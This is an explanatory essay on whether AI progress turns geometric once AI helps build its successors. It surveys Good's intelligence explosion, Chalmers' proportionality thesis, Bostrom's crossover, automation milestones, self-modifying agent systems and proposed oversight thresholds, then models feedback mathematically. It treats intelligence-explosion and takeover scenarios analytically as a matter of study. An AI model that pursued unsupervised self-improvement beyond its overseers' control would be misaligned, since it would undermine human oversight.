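# Does AI progress turn from slow to geometric once AI helps design its successors?

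## The claim and its background

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help make better ones. Writers on computing have discussed it since the 1950s, before any machine could do such work. AI companies now use their own models in research and engineering, so how fast the technology will change has become a practical question.

Some forecasters argue that AI progress was slow as long as people did all the work, because each improvement only added to the last. Once AI contributes meaningfully to the design of its successors, they say, progress becomes geometric, meaning it grows by a constant factor in each period, as money does at compound interest. A successor here is the next system a developer builds, whether a new model or an improved version of the current one.

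### How one model leads to the next

To build a new language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding agents, researchers propose changes to the network's design, to the way it learns or to the material it learns from. Many proposals fail, so researchers test them inexpensively by training small models with and without each change and comparing them. These experiments require computing power, or "compute", and people to choose them and interpret the results. Engineers write the software that spreads a training run over thousands of chips. Other staff collect and filter the data, which includes web pages, computer code, practice problems and human ratings of earlier models' answers.

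The main training run comes next. The model first learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection, then practises tasks for which it receives rewards. Training can last for months and needs a great deal of compute but few people. Testers then evaluate the model with tests they design, and the model uses more compute to answer them. What the staff learn throughout this process shapes their ideas for the next model.

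Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reduce the cycle to two linked steps. In the first, human labour and existing AI systems produce better algorithms, using compute to run experiments and the AI systems themselves. In the second, developers combine those algorithms with training compute and data to produce a more capable model. The steps form a loop when that model helps find still better algorithms. A developer can also build a better successor without new ideas, by training on more chips or more data, and AI help with research does not directly increase the supply of chips.

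### The argument in four steps

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the forecasters' claim runs as follows.

1. Before AI contributes, people supply each gain, and no gain enlarges the next.
2. Once AI contributes meaningfully, each gain enlarges the next.
3. A process in which each gain enlarges the next grows geometrically.
4. So a threshold separates a period of slow progress from a period of geometric progress.

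The argument does not specify what is growing. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a philosophical critique of such forecasts, distinguishes three parts in them: a quantity, accelerated growth of that quantity, and a resulting break in human history. Something that doubles every year rises by the same amount each year on a logarithmic scale, so one person can correctly describe a period as steady addition and another can correctly describe it as geometric growth. The four steps therefore have a definite meaning only for a stated measure, such as the compute used in training or the efficiency of the algorithms.

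### Good, Yudkowsky and Chalmers

The statistician I. J. Good raised the idea early and returned to it several times. In *Review of D. R. Hartree, Calculating Instruments and Machines*, Good (1951) mentioned a "threshold" between machines inferior and superior to a human, which a machine would probably reach if it "could do its own programming". In a lecture for IBM, Good (1959) imagined a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, that could design a better one, and wrote that an "explosion" would then "clearly" occur. He also guessed that no mechanical brain would be of much use until it came near a "critical size", after which the world would pass very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many.

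By 1962, Good's wording was more certain. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) expected that people would teach a machine about its own construction and ask it for a larger and more economical design, after which there would "unquestionably" be an explosive development in science. A note to the essay defines "explosive" as far faster than any previous development in any science, which describes the speed of progress but doesn't specify the shape of the curve.

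The passage that later writers quote comes from Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". The reasoning is sound up to the first better machine. An explosion also requires the step to repeat, which Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, observes is only implicit in the passage. The improvements must also stay large from one round to the next, and Good gave no argument that they would. Cunningham and colleagues quote the same sentence and answer that the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some scarce input slows the process.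 Good himself had allowed in his 1962 essay that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought this unlikely.

Good also put the turning point much later than the four-step argument does. His 1965 article describes a period before ultraintelligence in which people and machines do the best intellectual work together, a relationship others called "symbiotic". He expected their joint feats to attract large grants. Machines contribute meaningfully in that period, but Good predicted no explosion until a machine outclassed everyone.

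The term "recursive self-improvement" came later. Cunningham and colleagues credit Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, with popularising it in works of 2001 and 2008, and think he plausibly coined it. Writers have since used it in several incompatible senses, from any degree of AI help to full automation. Yudkowsky's own early use was strict. In a chapter published in 2007, he wrote that "true" recursive self-improvement appears only after an AI has achieved significant understanding and general intelligence (reproduced in Cunningham, 2026, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

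Yudkowsky extended Good's argument by considering how strong the feedback loop is. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), he took up the objection that progress in chips must already be recursive, since chip engineers use computers. He imagined that Intel's engineers had to work with ten-year-old computers, or received computers from ten years in the future in sealed boxes. He guessed that the usual eighteen months between doublings might become nineteen in the first case and seventeen in the second. If so, computers contribute to their successors, but a better computer does little to hasten the next one. One commenter disputed the guess because modern chip design depends on heavy simulation, and Yudkowsky replied that Intel could cluster older machines at modest cost. For contrast, he imagined researchers who themselves ran as software on the chips they designed. If chip speed doubled six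 times, their research would go 64 times faster.

In the comments on the same essay, the economist Robin Hanson objected that the word "recursive" was being used in two senses. It can mean growth that accelerates, but nobody yet knows which real situations qualify. It can also mean a loop of factors that each encourage the next. Some loops of that kind produce no acceleration, so nobody yet knows whether growth accelerates in this second sense. The objection applies to the four-step argument. An observer can establish that AI helps to build AI by looking inside a company, but inferring any particular growth curve also requires knowing how much each round of help yields.

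The philosopher of mind David Chalmers stated that further fact as a premise in *The Singularity* (2010). He uses "AI+" for a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. The first AI+ system, AI₁, exceeds its maker's intelligence by a margin δ. If every system in the line can create another that exceeds it by at least δ, the line AI₁, AI₂, AI₃ and so on eventually reaches AI++. Chalmers notes that δ should be a ratio, because an endless series of fixed steps on an arbitrary scale might add up to little.

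The argument depends most on the assumption that every system can do this. Chalmers calls it the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence "always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems". He describes it as the most crucial assumption in the argument and gives three ways it could fail. Intelligence may have an upper limit. More intelligent systems may be no better at design. Or returns may diminish, so that a 10 percent increase in one generation yields 5 percent in the next, then 2.5 percent, and so on. In that last case, the gains continue forever, but the total improvement never exceeds about 21 percent. Premise 2 therefore needs a stronger reading than its wording suggests, in which each gain leads to another that is at least proportionate.

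Chalmers restates the argument for any ability that increases along with the ability to create systems that have it, such as programming skill, so readers can accept it even if they doubt that "intelligence" names a single measurable thing. He adds that the process could in principle begin with a system far below human level, provided it could improve itself or design improved systems, though he found it far from obvious that such systems exist. This remark is the closest any of the three authors comes to the idea that partial help from a limited AI could be enough. The article drew 26 contributions to a symposium, and in his reply Chalmers expressed mild disappointment that none concentrated on the proportionality thesis.

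The word "threshold" in step 4 has no single source. Good used it in 1951 for a different boundary. According to *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI*, both Yudkowsky (2008) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) held that AI could start improving itself after reaching a certain threshold. In Cunningham's collection of definitions, the researchers Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) use "a critical threshold in AI development" to mean the arrival of systems able to replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company.

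The phrase "recursion threshold" can refer to at least three moments: when AI first makes a real contribution to a successor, when feedback becomes strong enough that progress keeps accelerating even with no growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs, and when AI takes over all of the work. The forecasters claim that the pattern changes at the first contribution. Good, like Eth and Davidson, puts the change at or beyond the point where machines can replace the human researchers, so none of them can be cited as an authority for a claim about partial help.

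### Progress before AI gave much help

AI progress was already fast by the most direct measures. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train leading models had grown by a factor of four to five a year since 2010. Algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability, also improved quickly. Cunningham and colleagues track it by the training compute needed to predict text as accurately as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. That compute fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 a year on average.

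The last part of that period includes help from AI coding tools, so the figure doesn't reflect human work alone. An earlier Epoch AI study mostly avoids this problem. It covered language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year. AI did contribute to AI research during those years. Ord lists a learned method for training neural networks from 2016 and a more efficient way of multiplying matrices from 2022, but he calls these examples minor, and they can hardly account for more than a small part of the growth.

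Multiplying the two rates gives a rough idea of their joint effect. If training compute grows fourfold in a year and each unit of it becomes 2.5 times as effective, a developer ends the year with the equivalent of ten times the compute. This growth is geometric rather than linear, and people produced it by spending more money, buying more and better chips, hiring more researchers and building on one another's published ideas.

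Prominent writers on the intelligence explosion treated the human-driven progress before it as exponential rather than slow. Good expected in 1962 that work on artificial intelligence would "expand exponentially" over the following eight years, with human programmers doing the work. Yudkowsky modelled the human-driven improvement of computer chips as an exponential curve. In Ord's sketch of an intelligence explosion, the opening phase is also exponential, at a pace set by "human-only research", and AI help then makes the growth rate itself climb.

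Premise 1 is therefore half right at best. People did supply nearly all the gains, but the gains came fast, and many of them made later ones easier or attracted the money that paid for them. If progress was already geometric, it could not become geometric at a recursion threshold. The threshold would have to mark a change from geometric growth at one rate to geometric growth at a much higher rate, or to super-exponential growth, in which the percentage rate itself keeps rising.

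### What each premise depends on

Premises 1 and 2 both rely on the word "contributes", and to date any change of pattern, one must decide whether a coding assistant counts as contributing or only a system that chooses the research. Premise 3 infers geometric growth from gains that feed on earlier gains, which is mathematically valid for only one strength of feedback. Whether premise 2 is true depends on how strong the feedback is in AI research. That strength depends on whether better AI finds improvements faster than the remaining ones become harder to find, and on how much of the work, such as waiting for experiments to finish, better AI doesn't speed up.

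Premise 3 also depends on time, because a constant gain per generation gives a constant gain per year only if generations keep the same length. Step 4 could fail even if all three premises hold, because AI's share of the work might rise too gradually for any date to separate the slow period from the geometric one. AI companies' records of how much their own models speed up research are evidence on whether premise 2 holds as of late 2026.

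## What counts as contributing to a successor

Software already does much of the work of developing a new AI model. It lays out the chips, spreads training runs across them and catches mistakes in code, and engineers used cruder versions of these tools decades ago. The phrase "meaningfully contributes" has to exclude some of this help if it is to mark a change in the pattern of progress. Writers on recursive self-improvement disagree about how much to exclude.

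In a note for METR, which tests AI models independently of their developers, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill found that people who use the term agree only on its core idea of feedback from what models can do to how models improve. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Elon Musk apply it to any such feedback. Nathan Lambert, who researches language models, reserves it for feedback strong enough to cause super-exponential growth. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, use it only for a system that needs no people.

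Cunningham's longer survey, which runs from Good in 1965 to Clark in 2026, found that later publications never adopted most of the terms it collects. Some of those terms describe economic growth rather than AI research. The economist William Nordhaus defined a singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20 percent a year, and Tom Davidson defined explosive growth as growth in world output of more than 30 percent a year. AI systems could redesign one another for years before growth reached either rate, so economic definitions are no test of whether AI contributes to its successors.

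### From any feedback to a measurable speed-up

The least demanding criterion is that a technology's outputs are used to improve that technology. Cunningham and colleagues observe that almost any technology since the dawn of humanity could meet it, and that AI has met it for a long time. Hammers meet it, for example, when a smith uses one to forge a better one. By this criterion, AI first contributed to a successor too long ago for that event to separate a slow period from a fast one.

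A speed-up over having no AI is a stricter test, because it requires comparing the work with and without AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), an essay by Favaro and Clark, reports that in March 2026, 130 members of the company's research teams estimated their output with a model called Mythos Preview relative to their output with no AI. The median estimate was about four times as high. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because METR's research shows that developers can overestimate such gains.

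This test has no natural cut-off for a meaningful contribution, whether at a speed-up of 1.1, 2 or 4. Its baseline can also mislead, because comparing a tool with no tool measures how much people rely on it, while the four-step argument depends on how much a better tool would add. Chip engineers could hardly lay out a modern processor by hand, so their software speeds up their work enormously. Yet in Yudkowsky's Intel example, even far better computers did little to speed up the development of the next chip.

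A large uplift can also happen just once. If researchers' output rises from one unit a month to four and stays there, progress speeds up and then continues at the new pace.

### Most of the work

Bostrom set a higher standard in *Superintelligence* (2014). His "crossover" is the point beyond which a system's own actions, more than other people's work on it, drive its further improvement. The idea belongs to a simple model:

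rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort put into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to turn that effort into improvement. Crossover concerns only where the effort comes from. If recalcitrance rises as fast as the effort does, a system can pass crossover and improve no faster than before.

*Superintelligence 6*, a post for an online reading group on the book, restates crossover as the point where most of a project's inputs are its own outputs. In its example, Google employees spend 0.5 percent of their working hours on searches. If Google makes its search engine 10 percent faster, they save 0.05 percent of their time, and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast as the last. To reach crossover, Google would have to supply nearly everything its staff rely on, including transport, meals and help with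 organising their thoughts. Improving all of that by 10 percent at once might make them close to 10 percent more productive.

The arithmetic works because Google's staff divide their hours among separate activities. Joint research by people and AI is harder to divide. Taken at face value, the Anthropic estimate implies that the staff would produce a quarter as much without AI, so removing the AI reduces output by 75 percent. If the AI could do nothing useful alone, removing the staff would reduce it by 100 percent. The two losses add up to 175 percent, and neither is a share of the work in Bostrom's sense. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra makes a similar point about farming in *Six Milestones for AI Automation* (2026), on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Giving up farm machinery would probably cut yields by well over 90 percent, but the machines would produce nothing if all the people left.

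Crossover also requires a boundary between the system and everyone else. In his review of the book on Overcoming Bias, Hanson quoted Bostrom's definition and asked how one small project could come to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Better software helps outsiders write software too, and a project that closes itself off to prevent this also loses revenue. Hanson was disputing the idea that a single project could take over the world within weeks, though he accepted that smarter machines might greatly raise overall growth. His objection still applies to crossover, which is harder for any one company to reach because a new model depends on chips, published research and software tools that others keep improving.

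### Progress without people

Cotra's milestones avoid the problem of dividing credit because each is defined by what would happen if the people or the machines were removed. AI reaches *adequacy* in a sector when removing all the humans would no longer stop output completely. It reaches *parity* when removing the AI systems would slow progress more than removing the humans would. It reaches *supremacy* when removing the humans would raise productivity, as in chess, where a human partner now makes the AI play worse. The order follows from the definitions. For example, parity requires adequacy, because removing the AI can reduce progress more than removing the humans only if removing the humans reduces it by less than 100 percent.

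In April 2026 Cotra thought that AI had probably not reached adequacy in AI research. If agents replaced all the human researchers, she expected them to get stuck and progress to stop within weeks. She was not certain, because tens of thousands of agents writing poor code might still advance the field a little over several years. Outsiders could easily miss when AI reaches adequacy, since no company would hand its research to systems that could only just manage it. She guessed that AI would reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within one more year. She expected parity to speed up progress massively, although people would probably still be better than AI at many important parts of the work.

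Favaro and Clark's threshold is a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and they wrote in June 2026 that "we are not there yet". Scribner (2026) used the same definition in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, published by the news site Axios in September. The article reported that researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI described their training of new models as increasingly automated. In the OpenAI example, AI systems ran experiments under human direction.

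Full autonomy specifies who does the work but leaves the pace open. A system that took ten years of blundering to build its successor would qualify, although it would have barely passed adequacy. Other definitions add a pace or a price:

- Cotra calls AI research fully automated when the leading company could dismiss its whole technical staff and lose less than 25 percent of its speed.
- Cunningham and colleagues require AI to match human researchers' improvements at equal cost. They add that companies might still employ people after that, because of regulation or slow adoption.
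- Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025), in Cunningham's survey, require 30 AI systems for every human researcher, each as capable as that person and thinking 30 times as fast. In thinking time, that is 900 researchers for each one replaced.

A forecast of "full automation" can therefore mean anything from a research programme that can barely continue to one with hundreds of times as much labour as before.

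Clark also uses the term in a weaker sense. *Import AI 460* (Clark, 2026), an issue of a newsletter on AI research, separates a "maximalist" version, in which an AI system can design its successor autonomously, from a "more prosaic" one, in which AI companies' productivity begins to compound. Clark gave the maximalist version a 60 percent chance of happening by the end of 2028 and argued that the prosaic version had already started at Anthropic. His essay with Favaro, published the same month, uses the term only for the maximalist version, so saying that version is "not there yet" is compatible with saying the prosaic one "has started".

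The prosaic version includes the word "compounding", so a speed-up alone would not satisfy it. Clark's main evidence was an eightfold rise in the amount of code Anthropic's staff merged into its shared codebase, and he conceded that it was not conclusive. More code per engineer may show that the staff work faster. To show compounding, Clark would also need evidence that the faster work produced better models and that those models sped up the staff again.

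### Strength of feedback as a separate test

Lambert's criterion concerns the effect of AI's help, not who does the work, so it does not belong on the scale from slight help to full autonomy. Cunningham and colleagues also focus on an effect. They avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term and ask whether acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning that it needs no growth in labour, compute or other outside inputs.

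AI's share of the work does not determine how strong the feedback is. Progress might slow down even if AI did all the research, because the remaining improvements had become too hard to find. Progress might also keep accelerating while people did much of the work, if better models sped up the rest enough. Favaro and Clark argue for something close to this second case. They write that even if Claude never learns to choose research problems well, a conservative reading of their evidence "still implies compounding acceleration", because each person would steer far more work. They also report that human review of code has become a new bottleneck at Anthropic, which limits how much acceleration their argument supports.

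Unlike a first contribution, which happens only once, sustained acceleration can stop and resume. Feedback that is strong enough one year may weaken the next if data, chips or human attention run short, so a company could cross this version of the recursion threshold, fall back and cross it again.

### Five hard cases

The table applies each criterion to five examples. For the two older tools, it compares having the tool with not having it, since few people would call either one AI. An example with a "no" under adequacy also fails parity and supremacy.

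| Case | Any feedback | Speed-up over going without | Crossover | Adequacy, parity, supremacy | Full autonomy | Feedback strong enough to sustain acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A compiler that compiles itself | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Chip-design software running on chips it helped design | Yes | Yes, very large | No | No | No | No |
| AlphaEvolve improving Gemini's training | Yes | Yes, for the parts it improves | Only within the search for an algorithm | No | No | Not shown |
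| GPT-5.3-Codex debugging its own training | Yes | Likely | Not shown | No | No | Not shown |
| A fixed model rewriting its surrounding software | Yes | Yes, on the tests that score it | Only within that software | No | No | No, gains tend to level off |

A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions a processor can run. Many compilers can translate their own source code. Suppose programmers improve one so that the programs it produces run 10 percent faster. They compile the new version with the old one, then compile it again with itself, and the compiler now runs about 10 percent faster too. A third round adds nothing, because a faster compiler still produces the same instructions. The compiler does help produce its successor, but each improvement speeds it up only once, and the next improvement has to come from the programmers.

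Chip-design software has a longer-lasting feedback loop, since better chips let engineers run more simulations when designing the next one. People still choose what to build, and factories still have to make it. Cunningham and colleagues cite research on semiconductors and other industries in which steady growth has required ever more research effort. If the feedback had been strong enough to sustain acceleration, growth would not have required that extra effort.

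AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses Google's Gemini language models to write candidate algorithms, then tests them automatically and builds on the better ones. Huxiu's *当AI开始自己造自己* ("When AI starts to build itself"), a Chinese article from 2026, reports that Google used this method for data centre scheduling, chip design and training AI models. Within one search, AlphaEvolve writes, tests and selects algorithms mostly without human help. People decide which algorithm to improve and what counts as a better result, and many others work on the rest of Gemini.

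OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes the coding model as the company's first that was "instrumental in creating itself". OpenAI's staff used early versions to help monitor and debug its training. Finding a fault in a training run contributes to a successor, since an undetected fault can waste weeks of compute. But we can infer little from this about how much sooner the next model arrived, and establishing crossover would also require evidence about all the other work involved in developing it.

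The last case depends on what counts as the system. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving AI, divides an agent into a trained model and a "harness", the software that gives the model its instructions, memory and tools. In some experimental systems, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, a model rewrites parts of the harness and keeps the versions that score better on a benchmark. The improved agent can then make the next round of changes, which creates feedback. But the model's trained parameters don't change, and people supply the benchmark.

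Liu and colleagues distinguish the agent from the "improver", the mechanism that proposes, tests and selects changes. An improver that stays the same can repeatedly produce better agents without getting better at improving them. They reserve "recursive self-improvement" for cases where the improver also improves. This definition is stricter than asking whether AI took part, and it matches premise 2 more closely, because one gain makes the next larger only if it makes the search for improvements more productive.

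### Is there a self that improves?

Several of these answers depend on where one draws the boundary around the system, and some critics doubt that any boundary encloses a "self". In OpenAI's phrase, for example, "itself" refers to a line of models together with the staff who used them. The finished GPT-5.3-Codex could not have helped to train itself because it did not yet exist, and earlier versions did the debugging.

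Salvaggio (2026) argues in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that a loop needs varied inputs to keep improving, whereas today's agents run as many copies of the same trained model. The loop also needs a signal that distinguishes better versions from worse ones, and people still supply much of it. Without that signal, Salvaggio expects each pass to amplify noise, like a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker.

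As evidence, Salvaggio cites an experiment in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. The agents designed and ran their own studies, and the papers' human authors graded the results. The agents managed the engineering but did badly at the rest of the research. They did not use feedback or abandon approaches that had plainly failed.

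This is good evidence against full autonomy, and it fits Cotra's expectation that unattended agents would get stuck. It is much weaker evidence against the prosaic version. When a company's staff choose the problems and judge the results, they can also decide when to start over, so the models don't need to. If better models make those people faster, the company has a feedback loop, even if no one can identify a self within it. The boundary of the self-improving system then has to include the whole company, with its people and chips.

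Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) try to define the self precisely in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. They start with the work of the mathematician John von Neumann, who in the late 1940s began studying how a machine could reproduce itself. Von Neumann noticed that machines usually make things simpler than themselves, while living organisms can produce descendants more complex than they are. He inferred a "critical size" of complication below which machines build simpler ones, and above which they can build others at least as complex as themselves and the process "can become explosive". His design for a self-reproducing machine has two parts, a working mechanism and a tape that describes the whole.

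Zhang and colleagues propose a similar threshold for AI: the ability to simulate itself, which they offer as a possible requirement for complete, autonomous self-improvement. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene implies that a program can obtain its own description and compute with it. They use this to construct a program that simulates its own code and so could try out changes to itself. To do this, a language model would need an adequate description of its parameters and of the machinery that runs them, though not a literal copy of every number. They judge that present models have only partial versions of this ability.

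Whether a system works from a description of itself does not determine whether progress is slow or fast. The self-compiling compiler has a complete description of itself, yet its gains stop after one extra round. AlphaEvolve can improve a piece of training code without any description of Gemini's parameters. A developer who trains a successor from scratch also needs to know training methods, but not the old model's inner workings. Zhang and colleagues prove that no general procedure can decide whether a change to a program is an improvement, so even a system with perfect knowledge of itself would still need experiments.

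### Drawing a line for oversight

Regulators also need a criterion, but they need it to decide when a development project requires stronger safeguards, whatever the growth curve looks like. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to distinguish routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. The article opens a series from an initiative that the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit research group, launched in August 2026 with the Future of Life Institute and a grant of $875,000. The initiative's team writes that there is broad agreement on the need for a new kind of oversight but "no consensus on what that should look like".

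Focusing on configurations is practical because an inspector can find out whether a system may change its own code, start a training run or approve its own results, but nobody can tell from an organisation chart how strong a feedback loop is. The drawback is that a heavily restricted system might still greatly speed up its developer's research, while an unrestricted one might achieve nothing.

The Huxiu article proposes a more detailed scale, with five levels:

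1. Ordinary research assistance, which would need no extra limits.
2. Automatic optimisation towards a fixed goal, which developers would have to isolate and log.
3. Systems that propose their own hypotheses and alter their own structure.
4. Systems that carry out most of the research process, which would need a special licence and continuous audits.
5. Complete recursive self-improvement, which the authorities would in principle forbid without supervision.

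By these definitions, AlphaEvolve fits the second level and a debugging assistant the first. To meet the article's standard for the complete version, a system must find its own shortcomings, propose changes, make them, undergo independent evaluation, and need less human labour in each round than in the one before. According to the article, no public example met the whole standard in July 2026. The labour requirement concerns a trend over several rounds, so even a company with full records could confirm it only after those rounds.

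### What came before any acceleration, and what may come after

Programmers were using self-compiling compilers by the early 1960s, and chip engineers have long designed new processors on computers built from old ones. Ord's examples of AI help with AI research go back to 2016. Each of these met the weakest criterion, and the older tools gave large speed-ups over working without them, but none brought a visible break in growth. Anyone who claims that progress turns from slow to geometric at AI's first contribution has to explain why these earlier contributions did not count.

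Requiring full autonomy has the opposite problem. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, November 2026) reports METR's estimate that AI research at Anthropic was progressing roughly twice as fast as in October 2025. METR attributed most of the change to the company's own use of AI. Anthropic withheld much of the underlying data from publication, and the estimate does not establish that the acceleration would continue without more people and chips. But if it is even roughly right, progress sped up while people were still choosing the problems and judging the results, so anyone who waited for full autonomy would notice the change too late.

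For premise 2, an AI system's contribution should be measured by how much sooner the next improvement arrives if the current model is slightly better. A system that writes most of a company's code can score low on this measure if the staff spend their time waiting for experiments, while one that only helps choose better experiments could score high.

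## Gains that add up and gains that feed on earlier gains

If a better model makes the next improvement arrive sooner, premise 2 of the four-step argument is true. By premise 3, progress should then grow geometrically. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rejects that inference because a feedback structure "supplies no growth law by itself". The two examples below show why, using round numbers chosen for easy calculation, not as estimates of real AI progress.

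In series-like growth, each gain comes from outside the system and does not depend on the level already reached:

level after n periods = starting level + gain 1 + gain 2 + … + gain n

In recurrence-like growth, one calculates the next level from the present level:

next level = present level + f(present level)

Here f is whatever rule determines the next gain from the present level. Ord uses this form for AI systems that build their successors, with one step for each cycle of the feedback loop.

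In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with a man who earns $100,000 a year and spends it all. He then buys one $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and spends the $500 as well. His cumulative earnings used to rise by $100,000 a year and now rise by $100,500. Past earnings contributed to later ones, but only once, so the total still grows by a fixed amount each year. If he instead held $100,000 in bonds at 5 percent and reinvested 80 percent of the interest, his holding would grow by 4 percent a year, and each year's addition would be larger than the last.

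To distinguish gains that add up from gains that feed on earlier gains, Yudkowsky imagines a man who unexpectedly receives $10,000. The windfall raises his income for years if he invests half of any money he gets, but has no lasting effect on it if he buys $100 of bonds a year regardless. For AI, the equivalent of the windfall is a slightly better model, and the test is whether it makes later improvements larger or brings them sooner.

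### The same rule with different exponents

Take a quantity A that starts at 1 and follows this rule:

next A = A + 0.5 × A^p

The exponent p is an elasticity. When the present level A is 1 percent higher, the next gain is about p percent higher.

| p | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Growth rate per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | Falls from 50% to 20% |
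| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.11 | 2.84 | 3.68 | Falls from 50% to 30% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3.38 | 5.06 | Stays at 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.63 | 6.07 | 24.49 | Rises from 50% to 304% |

When p = 0, growth is series-like because the present level has no effect (any positive number to the power of zero is 1). The other three rows are all recurrences in which each gain is larger than the last, but only p = 1 is geometric.

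With p = 0.5, the gains are 0.5, 0.61, 0.73 and 0.84. Each gain enlarges the next, which satisfies premise 2, but the gains grow more slowly than A, so A's percentage growth rate falls. After ten steps A is about 11, compared with 6 when p = 0 and 58 when p = 1. With p = 2, A grows faster than exponentially, passing 50,000 at the sixth step and a billion at the seventh. Premise 3 therefore fails as stated, because a process in which each gain enlarges the next can grow more slowly than geometrically, or much faster.

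Ord describes the same pattern for a system that improves continuously instead of in steps. An exponent of 0 gives a straight line, ½ gives quadratic growth, and 1 gives an exponential. Above 1, the continuous curve reaches infinity at a finite date. The stepwise rule can do this only if the steps become shorter and shorter, because each step adds a finite amount.

Cunningham and colleagues call exponential growth a "knife-edge" because it requires an elasticity of exactly one. But if the exponent is close to 1 and the number of steps is small, most people would still call the growth geometric. With p = 0.9, the four steps end at 4.7 instead of 5.1, and the growth rate falls from 50 to 44 percent. Premise 2, however, gives no reason to expect an exponent near 1 rather than near 0.5. Its value in AI research is an empirical question, which economists have tried to answer by fitting growth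 models to research data.

The gain also need not be a power of A. Ord supposes that A is the number of AI researchers and that each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of A, because researchers learn a little from one another's work. A then grows faster than any exponential but does not reach infinity in finite time.

The effect of feedback also depends on the growth curve it starts from. Yudkowsky models recursion by taking the formula that gave the level at each time and using it to give the rate of growth at each level. This substitution turns linear progress into exponential progress, which is the change the forecasters describe, and turns exponential progress into a curve that reaches infinity in finite time. AI progress was already close to geometric while people did nearly all the work, so feedback as strong as Yudkowsky's substitution would make it super-exponential. Weaker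 feedback might only make it somewhat faster.

### Loop gain and the multiplier

In the exponent example, nobody adds anything from outside after the start. At AI companies, people keep contributing improvements of their own, so a second example includes them. In each round people supply an outside gain of 10, and the previous round's gain brings a further gain of k times its size:

gain this round = 10 + k × last round's gain

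The loop gain, k, is how much further improvement one unit of improvement produces after one pass through the feedback loop. The table shows the size of each improvement, not the level reached.

| k | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | Stay at 10 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 15 | 17.5 | 18.75 | Level off at 20 |
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | Rise by 10 each time |
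| 1.2 | 10 | 22 | 36.4 | 53.7 | Rise without limit, by just over 20% a round in the end |

One can calculate where the gains level off. An outside gain of 10 brings 10k in the next round, 10k² in the round after that, and so on. After many rounds, the gain in any one round combines the latest outside contribution with what remains of all the earlier ones:

10 × (1 + k + k² + k³ + …)

If S is the sum in brackets, then multiplying S by k gives k + k² + k³ + …, which is S without its first term. So kS = S − 1, which means S = 1/(1 − k). This works only for k below one, since otherwise the terms don't shrink and the sum has no limit. The multiplier is 2 when k is 0.5, 5 when k is 0.8, and 10 when k is 0.9.

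Recursion begins as soon as k exceeds zero, but runaway growth requires k above one. When k is between zero and one, AI contributes to its successors in every round, and the gain per round rises but eventually levels off. When k is exactly one, the gain per round keeps rising by the same amount each time.

If AI development were fully automated and people stopped contributing, the outside gain would fall from 10 to zero. With k at 0.5, a gain of 20 would then be followed by gains of 10, 5 and 2.5, and progress would die away even though AI was doing all the work. Only a higher k would prevent this. Nuclear engineers use k in much the same way, for the average number of further fissions each fission causes. When k is below one, the fuel multiplies the effect of an outside neutron source, but the reaction dies away once operators switch the source off.

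Any positive k looks like acceleration at first. With k = 0.5, the second gain is 50% larger than the first, which could easily be mistaken for the start of explosive growth. The increases from one gain to the next are more informative. With k = 0.5 they are 5, 2.5 and 1.25, and with k = 1.2 they are 12, 14.4 and 17.3. Each increase is k times the one before, so in this example three gains are enough to calculate k.

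Real records are much less tidy, because the outside gain also changes from round to round. Values of k near one are especially hard to tell apart. With k = 0.95 the first four gains are 10, 19.5, 28.5 and 37.1, and with k = 1.05 they are 10, 20.5, 31.5 and 43.1. The gains eventually level off at 200 in the first case but keep growing without limit in the second. Ord warns that in feedback loops generally, small differences near a borderline lead to very different outcomes, and that the available measurements of intelligence are rough and noisy.

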